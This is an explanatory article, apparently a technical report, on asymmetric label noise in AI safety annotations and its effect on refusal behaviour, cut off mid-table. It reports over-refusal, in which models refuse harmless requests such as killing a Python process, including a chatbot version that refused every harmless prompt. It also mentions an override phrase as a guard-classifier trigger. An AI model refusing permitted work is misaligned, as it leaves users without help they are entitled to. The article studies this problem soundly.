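# Asymmetric label noise in safety annotations and its effect on refusal behaviour

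## Safety labels and the two ways they go wrong

A safety label records a judgement that a piece of text is harmful or benign. Developers of language models collect thousands of these labels from paid annotators, in-house specialists and other language models, and use them to train the systems that determine which requests a chatbot answers or refuses. Some of the labels are wrong. Statisticians call these errors label noise, and the noise is asymmetric when one kind of mistake happens at a higher rate than the other, for instance when annotators flag harmless text more often than they overlook harmful text.

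A safety label is wrong when it differs from the *reference label*, the one that careful adjudication under a stated policy would give (whether every disputed item has one is a separate problem). The policy matters because the same words can break one policy and not another. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's classifier for chatbot conversations to take account of the written policy, which is part of its input. For some training examples, they deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the label from unsafe to safe, but kept the conversation the same.

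The first practical question is when unequal error rates in the labels lead a trained system to refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. The second is which standard statistical remedies for noisy labels still work when the labels are judgements of harm.

### One request, three uses of its label

The question "How do I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a running computer program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a collection of test prompts, contrasts "kill a Python process" with "kill a person", which has nearly the same wording but the opposite reference label. A model that refuses the Python question commits an *over-refusal*, which means refusing a request that the policy allows. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains the term with almost the same question and notes that other writers call it exaggerated safety or false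 rejection. A model that explains how to kill a person commits an *under-refusal*, which means complying with a request that the policy requires it to refuse. Some replies fall between the two. If a model declines and then answers anyway, *XSTest* counts the reply as a partial refusal.

Now suppose an annotator skims the Python question, sees "kill" and marks it harmful. What happens next depends on what the developer is training.

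A guard classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or responses harmful or benign, often to block them. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) distinguish prompt moderation, which checks whether the user's request is unsafe, from response moderation, which checks whether the reply is unsafe given the request. A provider can run the first before the chatbot writes anything and the second afterwards. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues had a red team (specialists in provoking bad behaviour from models) label the prompt and the response separately as safe or unsafe in 13,997 prompt–response pairs. The model then learned to output "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability that its first word is "unsafe" serves as its harm score.

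Training raises the probability of whichever label an example carries. Suppose the guard currently gives the Python question a 2% chance of being unsafe. If the question is correctly labelled safe, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, and the model hardly changes. If it is wrongly labelled unsafe, the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, and the model changes considerably. After enough such mislabelled examples, the guard blocks the question, however well the chatbot behind it would have answered.

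A reward model scores responses, and its scores then train the chatbot. The usual raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label marking the better one. For the Python question, let response A give the command that stops the process and let response B apologise and decline. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores r into a probability of preference:

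P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores 2 points higher, there is an 88% chance that an annotator prefers A. Developers fit the scores by minimising −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its responses get high scores, after subtracting a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the original model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

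Developers use harm labels explicitly when they separate helpfulness from safety in training. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains two scoring models. The reward model learns from pairs of responses ranked for helpfulness. The cost model learns from pairs ranked for harm and from a safe-or-unsafe label on each response. This label pushes the response's cost above zero if annotators marked it harmful and below zero if they marked it harmless. Reinforcement learning then aims to maximise reward while keeping expected cost under a limit. The paper illustrates the tension between helpfulness and safety with a question about how to become a serial killer. The more helpful response does as the user asks, while the safer one refuses and mentions the legal risks. If annotators mistakenly label response A to the Python question as harmful, the same method treats a line of system administration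 like advice on murder.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate scoring model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it as widely used for safety training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from a known fact about RLHF. For any reward r, the chatbot that best trades reward against drift is

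π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives response y to prompt x, π_ref is the starting model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x). The Z term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference that the Bradley–Terry model needs. What remains is a loss written entirely in the chatbot's own probabilities, with y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other:

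−ln σ( β ln[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the two in the opposite order from the label.

This loss does not take a harm label as input, so *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the labels to rewrite the pairs beforehand. It leaves a pair alone if the preferred response is safe, swaps the two responses if only the preferred one is unsafe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) justifies the swap by subtracting a constant C from the reward of every unsafe response. Once C exceeds the difference in helpfulness, the safe response has the higher reward.

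So one mistaken label on response A reverses the Python pair, however strongly annotators preferred A, and the chatbot trains on the apology as the better answer. In the opposite mistake, an annotator overlooks the harm in a helpful reply to "How do I kill a person?", so the pair is not swapped and the chatbot trains towards compliance.

Over-refusal does not prove that the labels are wrong. A model may also refuse the Python question if its training data mostly paired "kill" with refusals, even when every one of those refusals was correctly labelled.

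### The two error rates

Write y for the reference label and ỹ for the label an annotator actually gave. The *false-alarm rate* ρ_b is the share of truly benign items that annotators label harmful. The *miss rate* ρ_h is the share of truly harmful items that annotators label benign. In symbols:

ρ_b = P(ỹ = harmful | y = benign)

ρ_h = P(ỹ = benign | y = harmful)

The subscript gives the true class, so the mislabelled Python question counts towards ρ_b. The two rates determine the *transition matrix*, a table of the probabilities that each true class receives each label.

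| Reference label | Annotator's label: benign | Annotator's label: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1 − ρ_b | ρ_b |
| Harmful | ρ_h | 1 − ρ_h |

Each row of the matrix sums to one, so with two classes ρ_b and ρ_h determine all of it. According to *GLiGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for cases that depend on the policy, and a three-by-three matrix has six free entries. Technical papers don't all orient the matrix the same way. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, put the true class in the rows, as above, while *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) puts it in the columns.

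Much of the theory also requires ρ_b + ρ_h < 1, a condition that Northcutt, Wu and Chuang (2017) call necessary in *Learning with Confident Examples*. This is equivalent to 1 − ρ_h > ρ_b, which means that a harmful item is more likely than a benign one to be labelled "harmful". If the sum is exactly one, the labels carry no information about the true class. If it is greater than one, a developer would do better to flip every label.

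The last symbol is the *harm probability* η(x), the probability that an item with content x has the reference label "harmful". For the Python question, η is close to 0. For "How do I get into a locked phone?", it may be well away from both 0 and 1, because owners and thieves type the same words and adjudicators who knew the context might label the two cases differently. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from label noise. It would remain even if annotators made no mistakes.

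### What the errors depend on

Noise is *symmetric* when ρ_b = ρ_h. For example, if a faulty annotation tool flips the labels on 5% of its records at random, whatever the text, both rates are 5%.

Under *class-conditional* noise, the two rates can differ, but every benign item has the same chance of a false alarm and every harmful item has the same chance of a miss. An ordinary labelling rule can produce it. *Safe RLHF* had annotators mark a question and its answer "safe" only if the pair posed no risk in any of 14 harm categories. An annotator might check the categories one by one and get 1% of the checks wrong, at random. A benign pair is then labelled safe only if all 14 checks are correct, so ρ_b = 1 − 0.99^14, about 13%. A pair that is harmful in exactly one category is labelled safe only if the annotator gets that category wrong and the other 13 right, so ρ_h = 0.01 × 0.99^13, about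 0.9%. Each check is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, but the noise is asymmetric because a single flagged category makes the whole pair unsafe.

With *content-dependent* noise (also called instance-dependent), the error rates vary with what the item says. An example is the annotator who flags a harmless prompt because it contains "kill". Suppose annotators flag 30% of the benign prompts that contain violent words and 1% of the other benign prompts, and that 5% of benign prompts contain such words. The overall ρ_b is 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 2.5%, which is far too low for the Python question and somewhat too high for benign prompts without violent words. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) shows that the constants in the transition matrix become functions of the content, ρ_b(x) and ρ_h(x), so a developer has to learn each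 rate as a function over all possible texts instead of as a single number.

Patrini and colleagues use "asymmetric" to mean class-conditional, but symmetric noise is also class-conditional, with equal rates, and content-dependent noise can be asymmetric, as in the example of the violent words. They also concede that the class-conditional model only approximates real errors. It suits classes that non-experts can't tell apart whichever instance they look at, such as similar breeds of dog. The Python question gives some reason to doubt that safety labels are like that, because one particular word misleads the annotator.

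### Error rates and the share of wrong labels

A developer might audit a dataset by sampling the items labelled harmful, asking an expert to judge them again, and reporting the share that were mislabelled. This share is easy to mistake for ρ_b, but it is a fraction of the items *labelled* harmful, whereas ρ_b is a fraction of the items that are *truly* benign.

Error rates can differ greatly depending on whether items are grouped by the annotators' label or by the reference label. Of 10,000 items, annotators labelled 3,000 harmful, and 20% of those labels are wrong. They labelled the other 7,000 benign, and 3% of those labels are wrong. Grouped by reference label, the annotators mislabelled 600 of the 7,390 benign items (8.1%) and 210 of the 2,610 harmful items (8.0%). These two rates are nearly equal, even though the 20% and 3% figures suggest that the annotators label items harmful far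 too readily.

| | Labelled benign | Labelled harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly benign | 6,790 | 600 | 7,390 |
| Truly harmful | 210 | 2,400 | 2,610 |
| Total | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

The false-alarm rate is ρ_b = 600/7,390, or 8.1%, and the miss rate is ρ_h = 210/2,610, or 8.0%, so the noise is effectively symmetric. Most of the wrong labels are "harmful" labels on benign items because there are nearly three times as many benign items to mislabel.

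Equal error rates in the two piles can also mean unequal noise rates. Suppose 10% of the items labelled harmful and 10% of the items labelled benign are mislabelled. That gives 300 false alarms among 6,600 truly benign items and 700 misses among 3,400 truly harmful ones, so ρ_b is 4.5% and ρ_h is 20.6%.

Northcutt and colleagues call the wrong shares "inverse noise rates", and Blanchard and colleagues speak of contamination (the wrong share of each given label) as opposed to label flipping (the error rate in each true class). Bayes' rule converts one into the other. Let p be the share of items that are truly harmful and q the share labelled harmful. Then:

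wrong share of "harmful" labels = ρ_b(1 − p)/q

wrong share of "benign" labels = ρ_h p/(1 − q)

In the table, p is 0.261 and q is 0.3, which reproduce the audit's 20% and 3%. The share of "harmful" labels that are wrong is the relevant figure for deciding how far to trust a given one. A correction built on the transition matrix requires ρ_b and ρ_h instead, and using the audit figures in their place will make the correction wrong.

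Because these formulas depend on p, label noise also needs to be distinguished from class imbalance, which is an unequal number of harmful and benign items. The Llama Guard data contain 7,228 prompts labelled safe and only 89 in the category of suicide and self-harm. Those counts describe the mix of the data, not the accuracy of the labels. But imbalance does affect what share of the "harmful" labels are wrong at a given error rate. If both error rates are 8% and only 100 of 10,000 items are truly harmful, annotators will correctly label 92 of the harmful items and wrongly label 792 of the 9,900 benign items as harmful. About 90% of the "harmful" labels will then be wrong, even though the noise is symmetric.

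A common fix for class imbalance can even create asymmetry. Suppose a developer randomly duplicates items from the 3,000 labelled harmful in the table's dataset until there are 7,000. This duplicates the mislabelled items too, so the enlarged set contains about 1,400 truly benign items and 5,600 truly harmful ones. Without any change to the labels, the false-alarm rate rises to 1,400/8,190, about 17%, and the miss rate falls to 210/5,810, under 4%.

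## When a disputed safety label counts as an error

Both ρ_b and ρ_h count departures from the reference label. Anyone who reports these rates for a safety dataset relies on an argument that usually goes unstated:

1. Every item has a reference label.
2. Annotators are trying to give that label.
3. A label that departs from it is an error.

Comparing labels with adjudicated answers measures the annotators' mistakes if all this is true. Otherwise, it partly measures something else, and correcting for noise may erase a minority's views or the effects of a different policy.

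### Whether every item has a correct label

Suppose a chatbot quotes a song lyric containing an offensive word. In some community, 30% of people find the quotation harmful and 70% do not, and annotators drawn from that community report their own views honestly. A developer who uses the majority view as the reference label will record a false-alarm rate of 30% on this item, although the annotators made no mistakes and only disagree about whether the quotation is harmful.

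Research on human label variation, including the DICES dataset of safety ratings from diverse raters, treats this kind of disagreement as information to keep. Its supporters worry about losing minority views, which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls majoritarian collapse. This happens when developers remove outlying annotators or average away their answers as noise. Coyne notes an argument from standpoint epistemology (the theory that social position affects what a person can know) that often only people in the relevant situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. If so, the 30% may have noticed a real harm, in which case the majority label would be the mistaken one.

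The usual reply is that a label can be right or wrong relative to a written policy, whatever one thinks of the policy. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), for example, is a dataset of question–answer pairs that more than 70 crowdworkers labelled for safety. Under its annotation guide, a factual mistake makes an answer unsafe only if it concerns personal safety, law or morality. An answer that describes the events of January 6th, 2021 as a Ukrainian presidential election is therefore safe, while one that approves of eating 4,000 mg of salt is unsafe. An annotator who marks the January 6th answer unsafe may have a defensible view of misinformation, but the label is an error under this policy.

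The project's history gives the reply some support. For the first two weeks, annotators judged safety and ranked the responses in a single step. They and the researchers disagreed so much about what counts as harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable. The two main disputes were about how far an answer's correctness bears on its harmlessness and how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. The team then split the safety judgement into 14 harm categories and moved the ranking to a second stage, and agreement in its quality-control tests rose by about 15%. So at least part of the disagreement came from vague criteria. This doesn't refute the critics, though, because paid annotators can learn to apply a rule they reject, which moves the dispute over values to whoever writes the policy.

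Policies also leave some cases undecided. The BeaverTails guide calls for neutral answers on controversial topics but treats some moral questions as beyond dispute, and it gives only a few examples of each. Two careful adjudicators could classify a new topic differently. Unless the policy's writers decide the case, the item has no reference label, so an annotator's label can't be an error. The first premise is therefore true only relative to a policy, and only for the items that the policy settles.

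### What annotators are trying to do

Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play, and "error" means something different in each.

Under the *extension* model, annotators answer as the designers would if they had the time. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Its developers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they selected annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with the researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75%. Under the extension model, an error is any label the designers would overrule, so the designers' own labels are the right test and both error rates are well defined.

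Under the *evidence* model, annotators supply information the designers lack. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct. A label is then an error if it gets the fact wrong, and the designers' own labels can be wrong in the same way. The information may instead be what a community thinks, as with the song lyric, where the right answer is "30% find it harmful". A single "harmful" label is then an error only if the annotator misreports their own view or, when asked what most people would think, misjudges that.

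Under the *authority* model, annotators have the authority to settle the question because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". One example is jury learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues that lets a developer choose which groups determine a classifier's output and in what proportions. Such a panel cannot be mistaken about a standard that its own vote creates, but it can still go wrong if a member clicks the wrong button, if the panel is unrepresentative, or if its verdict isn't a reasonable view of harmfulness.

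The two error rates therefore make sense when annotators extend a policy or report facts, but not when they speak for a community or decide on its behalf. In those last two cases, Coyne advises against using agreement rates or designers' "gold" labels to test annotators' labels.

Real projects mix these roles. Coyne argues that vague instructions, such as InstructGPT's request to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", leave annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgement, and that this may partly explain low agreement. BeaverTails looks mostly like extension, since a quality-control department in regular contact with the researchers rechecked the labels. But Ji and colleagues also describe their crowdworkers as exercising judgement based on "universal values", which sounds more like evidence. Their 14 categories include offensive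 language, which Coyne would treat as a matter of community opinion, and political controversy, which Coyne would leave to a representative body. A single pair of error rates for the whole dataset would therefore combine different kinds of error, and would include questions on which annotators can hardly be wrong at all.

### Slips, borderline cases and mismatched policies

Even when annotators are applying a written policy, a label that fails to match the reference isn't always their mistake.

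A slip is a clear error, such as the hurried "harmful" label on the Python question. The annotator would change that label if shown the question again under the same policy. But annotators disagree about borderline cases, such as the question about getting into a locked phone, and may still disagree after a second look.

A policy mismatch arises when someone checks labels against a rule that the annotators weren't following. BeaverTails annotators label a question and its answer together, and under their guidelines a good answer can remove the risk of a harmful question. If a user asks how to make methamphetamine and the chatbot refuses, they should label the pair safe. Annotators who label prompts alone would mark the same question harmful. Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful prompts, of which the chatbot refused 400, and checks the pair labels against prompt labels. The apparent miss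 rate will be at least 40%, even if every annotator followed the instructions.

An audit in *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate these cases after the fact. CourtGuard is a system in which language models debate whether a response breaks a written policy. When CourtGuard's verdict contradicted a benchmark's label, the team changed the label only if three human auditors all agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. They changed 14.67% of the labels in their BeaverTails sample and 14.44% in their sample of ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations.

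Suleymanov and colleagues warn that a changed label doesn't imply that the benchmark was wrong, so these figures can't be read directly as error rates. Many changes reflect different policies, different units of annotation or borderline content. The WildGuard benchmark, for example, records separately whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the model refused. A response that opens with a refusal and then helps anyway can count as both a refusal and harmful, and combining those fields into one verdict creates disagreements that the annotators didn't cause. HarmBench, which measures whether attacks on a model succeed, counts an attack as successful only if the response is an unambiguous instance of the harmful behaviour. A response that only makes the behaviour easier can therefore break a usage policy without counting as a successful attack.

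An annotator for the JailJudge benchmark gave the label "safe" to a response that recommended cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. The auditors changed the label to "unsafe" under the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium. "Unsafe" may well be the better label for training a chatbot, but whether the original annotator made a mistake depends on JailJudge's own policy.

The audit is also an incomplete count of errors, because it misses any item that both CourtGuard and the original annotators got wrong. The examples in the paper's main text all change from safe to unsafe, but across all eight benchmarks the number of items labelled unsafe fell from 817 to 799 out of 1,785. The audit therefore does not show a simple tendency to miss harm in the original labelling.

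### Relative labels read as absolute ones

A preference pair records a comparison, so the response that annotators chose as safer can still be harmful. Treating their choice as a judgment that the response is safe can make a dataset look almost entirely mislabelled.

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) filtered two datasets for pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. They took 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, whose annotators ranked responses by safety, and 49,388 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each response safe or unsafe. It labelled 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF safe. Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs passed the filter.

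Kumar and colleagues discuss these results under the heading of label noise and describe the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as "effectively inverted". Their own totals suggest otherwise. They report how often the chosen response was unsafe, how often the rejected one was safe, and how many pairs passed the filter, which is enough to work out all four combinations:

| GPT-4o-mini's judgement of the pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
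|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the last row contains pairs that a safety ranking would have to reverse. In PKU-SafeRLHF, nearly all the discarded pairs contain two unsafe responses, and "A is safer than B" may still be true of them. In HH-RLHF, most contain two safe responses. Kumar and colleagues explain this by saying that "rejected" in HH-RLHF means less helpful. That explanation is probably incomplete, since Ji and colleagues describe Anthropic's data as covering harmlessness as well, but on either account "rejected" does not mean "unsafe".

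These percentages come from a model's judgements, which are sometimes wrong. Kumar and colleagues compared the model's labels with human labels on 200 other responses and found 93% agreement. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the model labelled a response safe that the humans had labelled unsafe. If it erred the same way here, 87.2% is too high and 82.2% is too low. The entries in the last row are smaller than the model's error rate, so they support calling these cases rare but don't give a precise figure.

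Correct relative labels can still be bad training data. When both answers in a pair are harmful, DPO raises the probability of the less harmful one relative to the other, and the pair contains no refusal for the model to learn from. This is a reason to discard such pairs, as SafeDPO does, but not to apply a noise correction, because the labels are already correct.

### What an agreement rate reveals

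Many datasets have no adjudicated labels, only an agreement rate. For the larger version of BeaverTails, in which each question–answer pair received 3.34 annotations on average, Ji and colleagues report 81.68% agreement on the safe-or-unsafe label. Annotators marked 55.36% of items unsafe, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree about 51% of the time, which means the labels are far from random. Annotators agreed much less often, 60.91% of the time, on which response was more harmless, even though the rules required them to rank every safe response above every unsafe one.

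To see what 81.68% implies for the error rates, suppose that it is the chance that two annotators give an item the same label, and that their errors are independent once the true class is fixed. Two annotators disagree about a benign item when exactly one of them raises a false alarm, which has probability 2ρ_b(1 − ρ_b). The same reasoning applies to misses. With p and q again the shares of items that are truly harmful and labelled harmful:

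disagreement rate = 2(1 − p)ρ_b(1 − ρ_b) + 2pρ_h(1 − ρ_h) = 0.1832

q = (1 − p)ρ_b + p(1 − ρ_h) = 0.5536

These are two equations in three unknowns, so many combinations fit equally well. Three of them are:

| Kind of noise | ρ_b | ρ_h | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 20.5% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Symmetric | 10.2% | 10.2% | 56.7% |
| Misses only | 0% | 16.5% | 66.3% |

Under these assumptions, and if ρ_b + ρ_h < 1, the agreement rate limits ρ_b to at most 20.5% and ρ_h to at most 16.5%. It does not determine which of the two is larger, the question that matters for asymmetric noise.

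Even the caps assume that annotators err independently, which is doubtful for safety labels. If every annotator flags harmless questions containing "kill", they agree perfectly on those questions and are all wrong, so the true ρ_b can be far above the cap. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their crowdworkers have similar cultural backgrounds, which makes shared mistakes more likely. The rates could also be lower than in any row of the table. If annotators split evenly on 36.6% of the items because they were borderline, and labelled the rest correctly, agreement would again be about 81.7%, with no errors on any item that the policy settles.

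### A working standard

For measuring ρ_b and ρ_h, a label is an error if careful adjudicators would reverse it after applying the policy the annotators were given to the same unit of text and answering the same question. The unit may be a prompt, a response or the two together. The question may be "is this harmful?" or "which of these is safer?", and adjudicators cannot mark an answer to one question wrong because it doesn't answer the other.

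Items on which careful adjudicators remain split have no reference label and do not count toward either rate. The share of adjudicators who call such an item harmful can be used to estimate its harm probability η. The standard does not apply to labels that record a community's opinion or settle a question by vote. A developer who "corrects" those labels is overwriting the answers that annotators were asked to give.

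This standard takes the policy as given. A dataset can have no label errors and still train a chatbot to refuse questions that most people would want answered, because the policy forbids answering them. Fixing that requires changing the policy.

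## How often annotators err in each direction, and why

Two annotators who understand a policy equally well can still make different mistakes if one marks anything doubtful as harmful and the other marks it as acceptable. Signal detection theory, a model of decision-making, separates this tendency to favour one label from skill. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which describes methods from a large technology company, applies the theory to people who judge whether posts are bullying.

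### A threshold for "harmful"

In this model, an annotator who reads an item gathers evidence that it breaks the policy, and answers "harmful" if the evidence exceeds a threshold t, called the criterion. The strength of the evidence varies from item to item. For benign items it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For harmful items it follows a bell curve of the same width with mean d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"). The distance d′ is the annotator's sensitivity, or how well they tell the two classes apart. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

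ρ_b = 1 − Φ(t)

ρ_h = Φ(t − d′)

For an annotator with d′ = 2, a neutral criterion lies halfway between the two means, at t = 1, and makes both error rates 15.9%. Moving the criterion half a unit towards caution raises the false-alarm rate to 30.9% and cuts the miss rate to 6.7%, although the annotator's skill, d′, is unchanged.

| Criterion (d′ = 2) | ρ_b | ρ_h |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, t = 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
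| Neutral, t = 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Lenient, t = 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Very lenient, t = 2.1 | 1.8% | 54% |

Any of these criteria can be sensible. With p again the share of items that are truly harmful, a criterion of t minimises the total cost of errors when a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, where

c = ((1 − p)/p) · exp(d′²/2 − t·d′).

When half the items are harmful, the cautious criterion suits someone who thinks a miss is 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. When only 10% are harmful and both errors matter equally, the very lenient criterion is best. It cuts the overall share of wrong labels from 15.9% to about 7%, even though the annotator misses more than half of the harmful items. Paying annotators for overall accuracy on mostly benign data therefore rewards them for using a lenient criterion, which makes them miss more harmful items.

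The formulas can also be inverted to get t and d′ from the error rates, using t = Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ_b) and d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(ρ_h). But error rates depend on how many easy items a dataset contains, as well as on the annotator. *Fairness On The Ground* gives the example of "Happy birthday!", a post that no moderation system would remove. Suppose the cautious annotator labels 1,000 difficult benign posts, and the developer then adds 9,000 birthday greetings. The false-alarm rate drops from 30.9% to about 3.1%, which is below the miss rate of 6.7%, so the same annotator now looks lenient.

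The model also fits badly when a dataset mixes obviously harmful, obviously benign and ambiguous posts. It assumes that the two curves are equally wide, but *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version in which the evidence varies more when a signal is present. Testing for unequal widths requires confidence ratings, because each confidence level acts as an additional criterion, whereas yes-or-no labels provide only one.

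### Instructions that leave the criterion open

If a policy does not tell annotators how to treat doubtful cases, they have to choose a criterion themselves. Drawing on OpenAI's experience, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that annotators with underspecified instructions may fall back on personal biases, which can make the trained model too cautious or judgemental. Their example is more about the content of replies than the criterion for doubtful cases. Some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which does not help users elsewhere.

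Their data include 880 test prompts for which human annotators and an automatic labeller each decided how a chatbot should respond. The humans marked 316 as prompts to answer, and the automatic labeller marked 375. So the humans were more cautious, but without adjudicated labels this doesn't show that they were too cautious.

Mu and colleagues also trained a chatbot on safety ratings from annotators who had detailed guidelines and months of practice. In a human evaluation, 100% of its responses were free of disallowed content, compared with 93.6% for a chatbot trained only to be helpful. But it answered only 84.7% of the harmless prompts, compared with 98.1% for the other chatbot. A high ρ_b is not the only possible cause. An earlier version had refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation because the reward model's data had too few badly rated refusals, which could happen even if every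 label was correct. Only a third of the harmless prompts in that data came with a badly rated refusal, so the data contained three times as many well-rated refusals as badly rated ones. After the team added badly rated refusals to the harmless prompts, the retrained model no longer refused everything.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is weaker evidence. It mentions undesired behaviour on prompts where the instructions to labellers were underspecified, and an early model that refused innocuous requests, but it does not claim that one caused the other.

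Annotators may also apply a reasonable criterion to the wrong text. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fits a model to each annotator's labels in DICES to find out what drives their judgments. Annotators were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, so a refusal should count as safe however harmful the prompt was. Some labelled the whole exchange instead. This mistake mainly raises ρ_b because it leads annotators to label good refusals as harmful. It matters less for harmful responses, since they make the whole exchange harmful too.

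### Trigger words, dialects and identities

An annotator with a neutral criterion can still make one-sided errors on particular kinds of item. Suppose the word "kill" adds one unit of evidence of harm. With d′ = 2 and t = 1, the annotator will flag 50% of the benign prompts that contain it, instead of 15.9%. If polite wording removes one unit, the annotator will also miss 50% of politely worded harmful requests. Which error rate is higher overall depends on the mix of items. The same annotator would look overcautious on test prompts like those in XSTest and lax on a collection of polite fraud requests.

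Guard classifiers make similar mistakes. The *GLiGuard* classifier sometimes flags harmless questions about family gatherings or romantic interest. It also flags prompts that open with "ignore all previous instructions", even if the rest of the prompt is benign.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) cites Sap and colleagues (2022) as evidence that annotators' identities and beliefs affect how they label harmful language. Signal detection theory helps distinguish two ways this could happen. Suppose annotators flag 30.9% of the benign posts written in a particular dialect but only 15.9% of other benign posts. They may be holding speakers of the dialect to a stricter standard, in which case d′ is still 2, t has fallen to 0.5, and they miss only 6.7% of the harmful posts in the dialect. Or they may understand the dialect less well, in which case, with d′ = 1 and a neutral criterion, they also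 miss 30.9% of the harmful posts.

We can't tell these explanations apart from the false-alarm rate alone, and they call for different remedies. *Fairness On The Ground* suggests nudging individual labellers who are too strict, and reviewing the guidelines and how labellers are selected if the problem is widespread. If annotators don't understand a dialect, posts in that dialect need to go to people who do. The same test applies to benign mentions of a religion or ethnic group, which can act as trigger words.

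### Rare harm and tired annotators

People who search for rare things tend to miss them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of trials containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier research consistently attributes this mainly to a shift in criterion, with false alarms typically falling as misses rise. Annotators who read mostly benign conversations might therefore overlook the occasional harmful one.

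That prediction depends on feedback. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to identify cancerous blood cells, and reduced the share of cancerous cells from 50% to 20% partway through. When participants learned after each image whether they were right, they became more reluctant to call a cell cancerous. Without feedback, they shifted little or not at all. For example, novices who completed the feedback condition first had an average criterion in the later no-feedback condition of 0.89 units on the lenient side of neutral before the change and 0.91 after it.

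The effect can even reverse. Lyu and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which participants, who received no feedback, judged more of the ambiguous research proposals unethical as unethical proposals became rarer. Judging harm in a chat log seems closer to this task than to spotting a gun in a suitcase, because the boundary is less clear. If so, ρ_b might rise as harm becomes rarer when annotators don't know that harm is rare and never learn whether their labels were right. Telling them the base rate could instead make them miss more harm, since participants in another experiment missed more targets when they knew that targets were rare, even without feedback. These are extrapolations to safety labels from experiments on cells, faces and research proposals.

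The evidence for fatigue is even more indirect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* cites vigilance studies suggesting that people find rare items less often, but the targets in those studies appeared only briefly, whereas a prompt stays on the screen until the annotator moves on. *Fairness On The Ground* adds that labellers who don't care about errors may rush, which would lower d′. If skimming a long transcript halves d′ from 2 to 1 while t stays at 1, the miss rate rises from 15.9% to 50% and the false-alarm rate stays the same. Skimming the Python question makes a false alarm more likely instead, because the reader has to get past "kill" to see that the question is harmless.

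### Language models as annotators

When language models do the labelling, both error rates are easier to measure. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. The table gives the average error rates for six models. The values in the last two columns are calculated from those averages using the signal detection formulas. A negative shift means that the model leans towards "harmful".

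| Model | ρ_b | ρ_h | d′ | Shift from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.4 | −1.2 |
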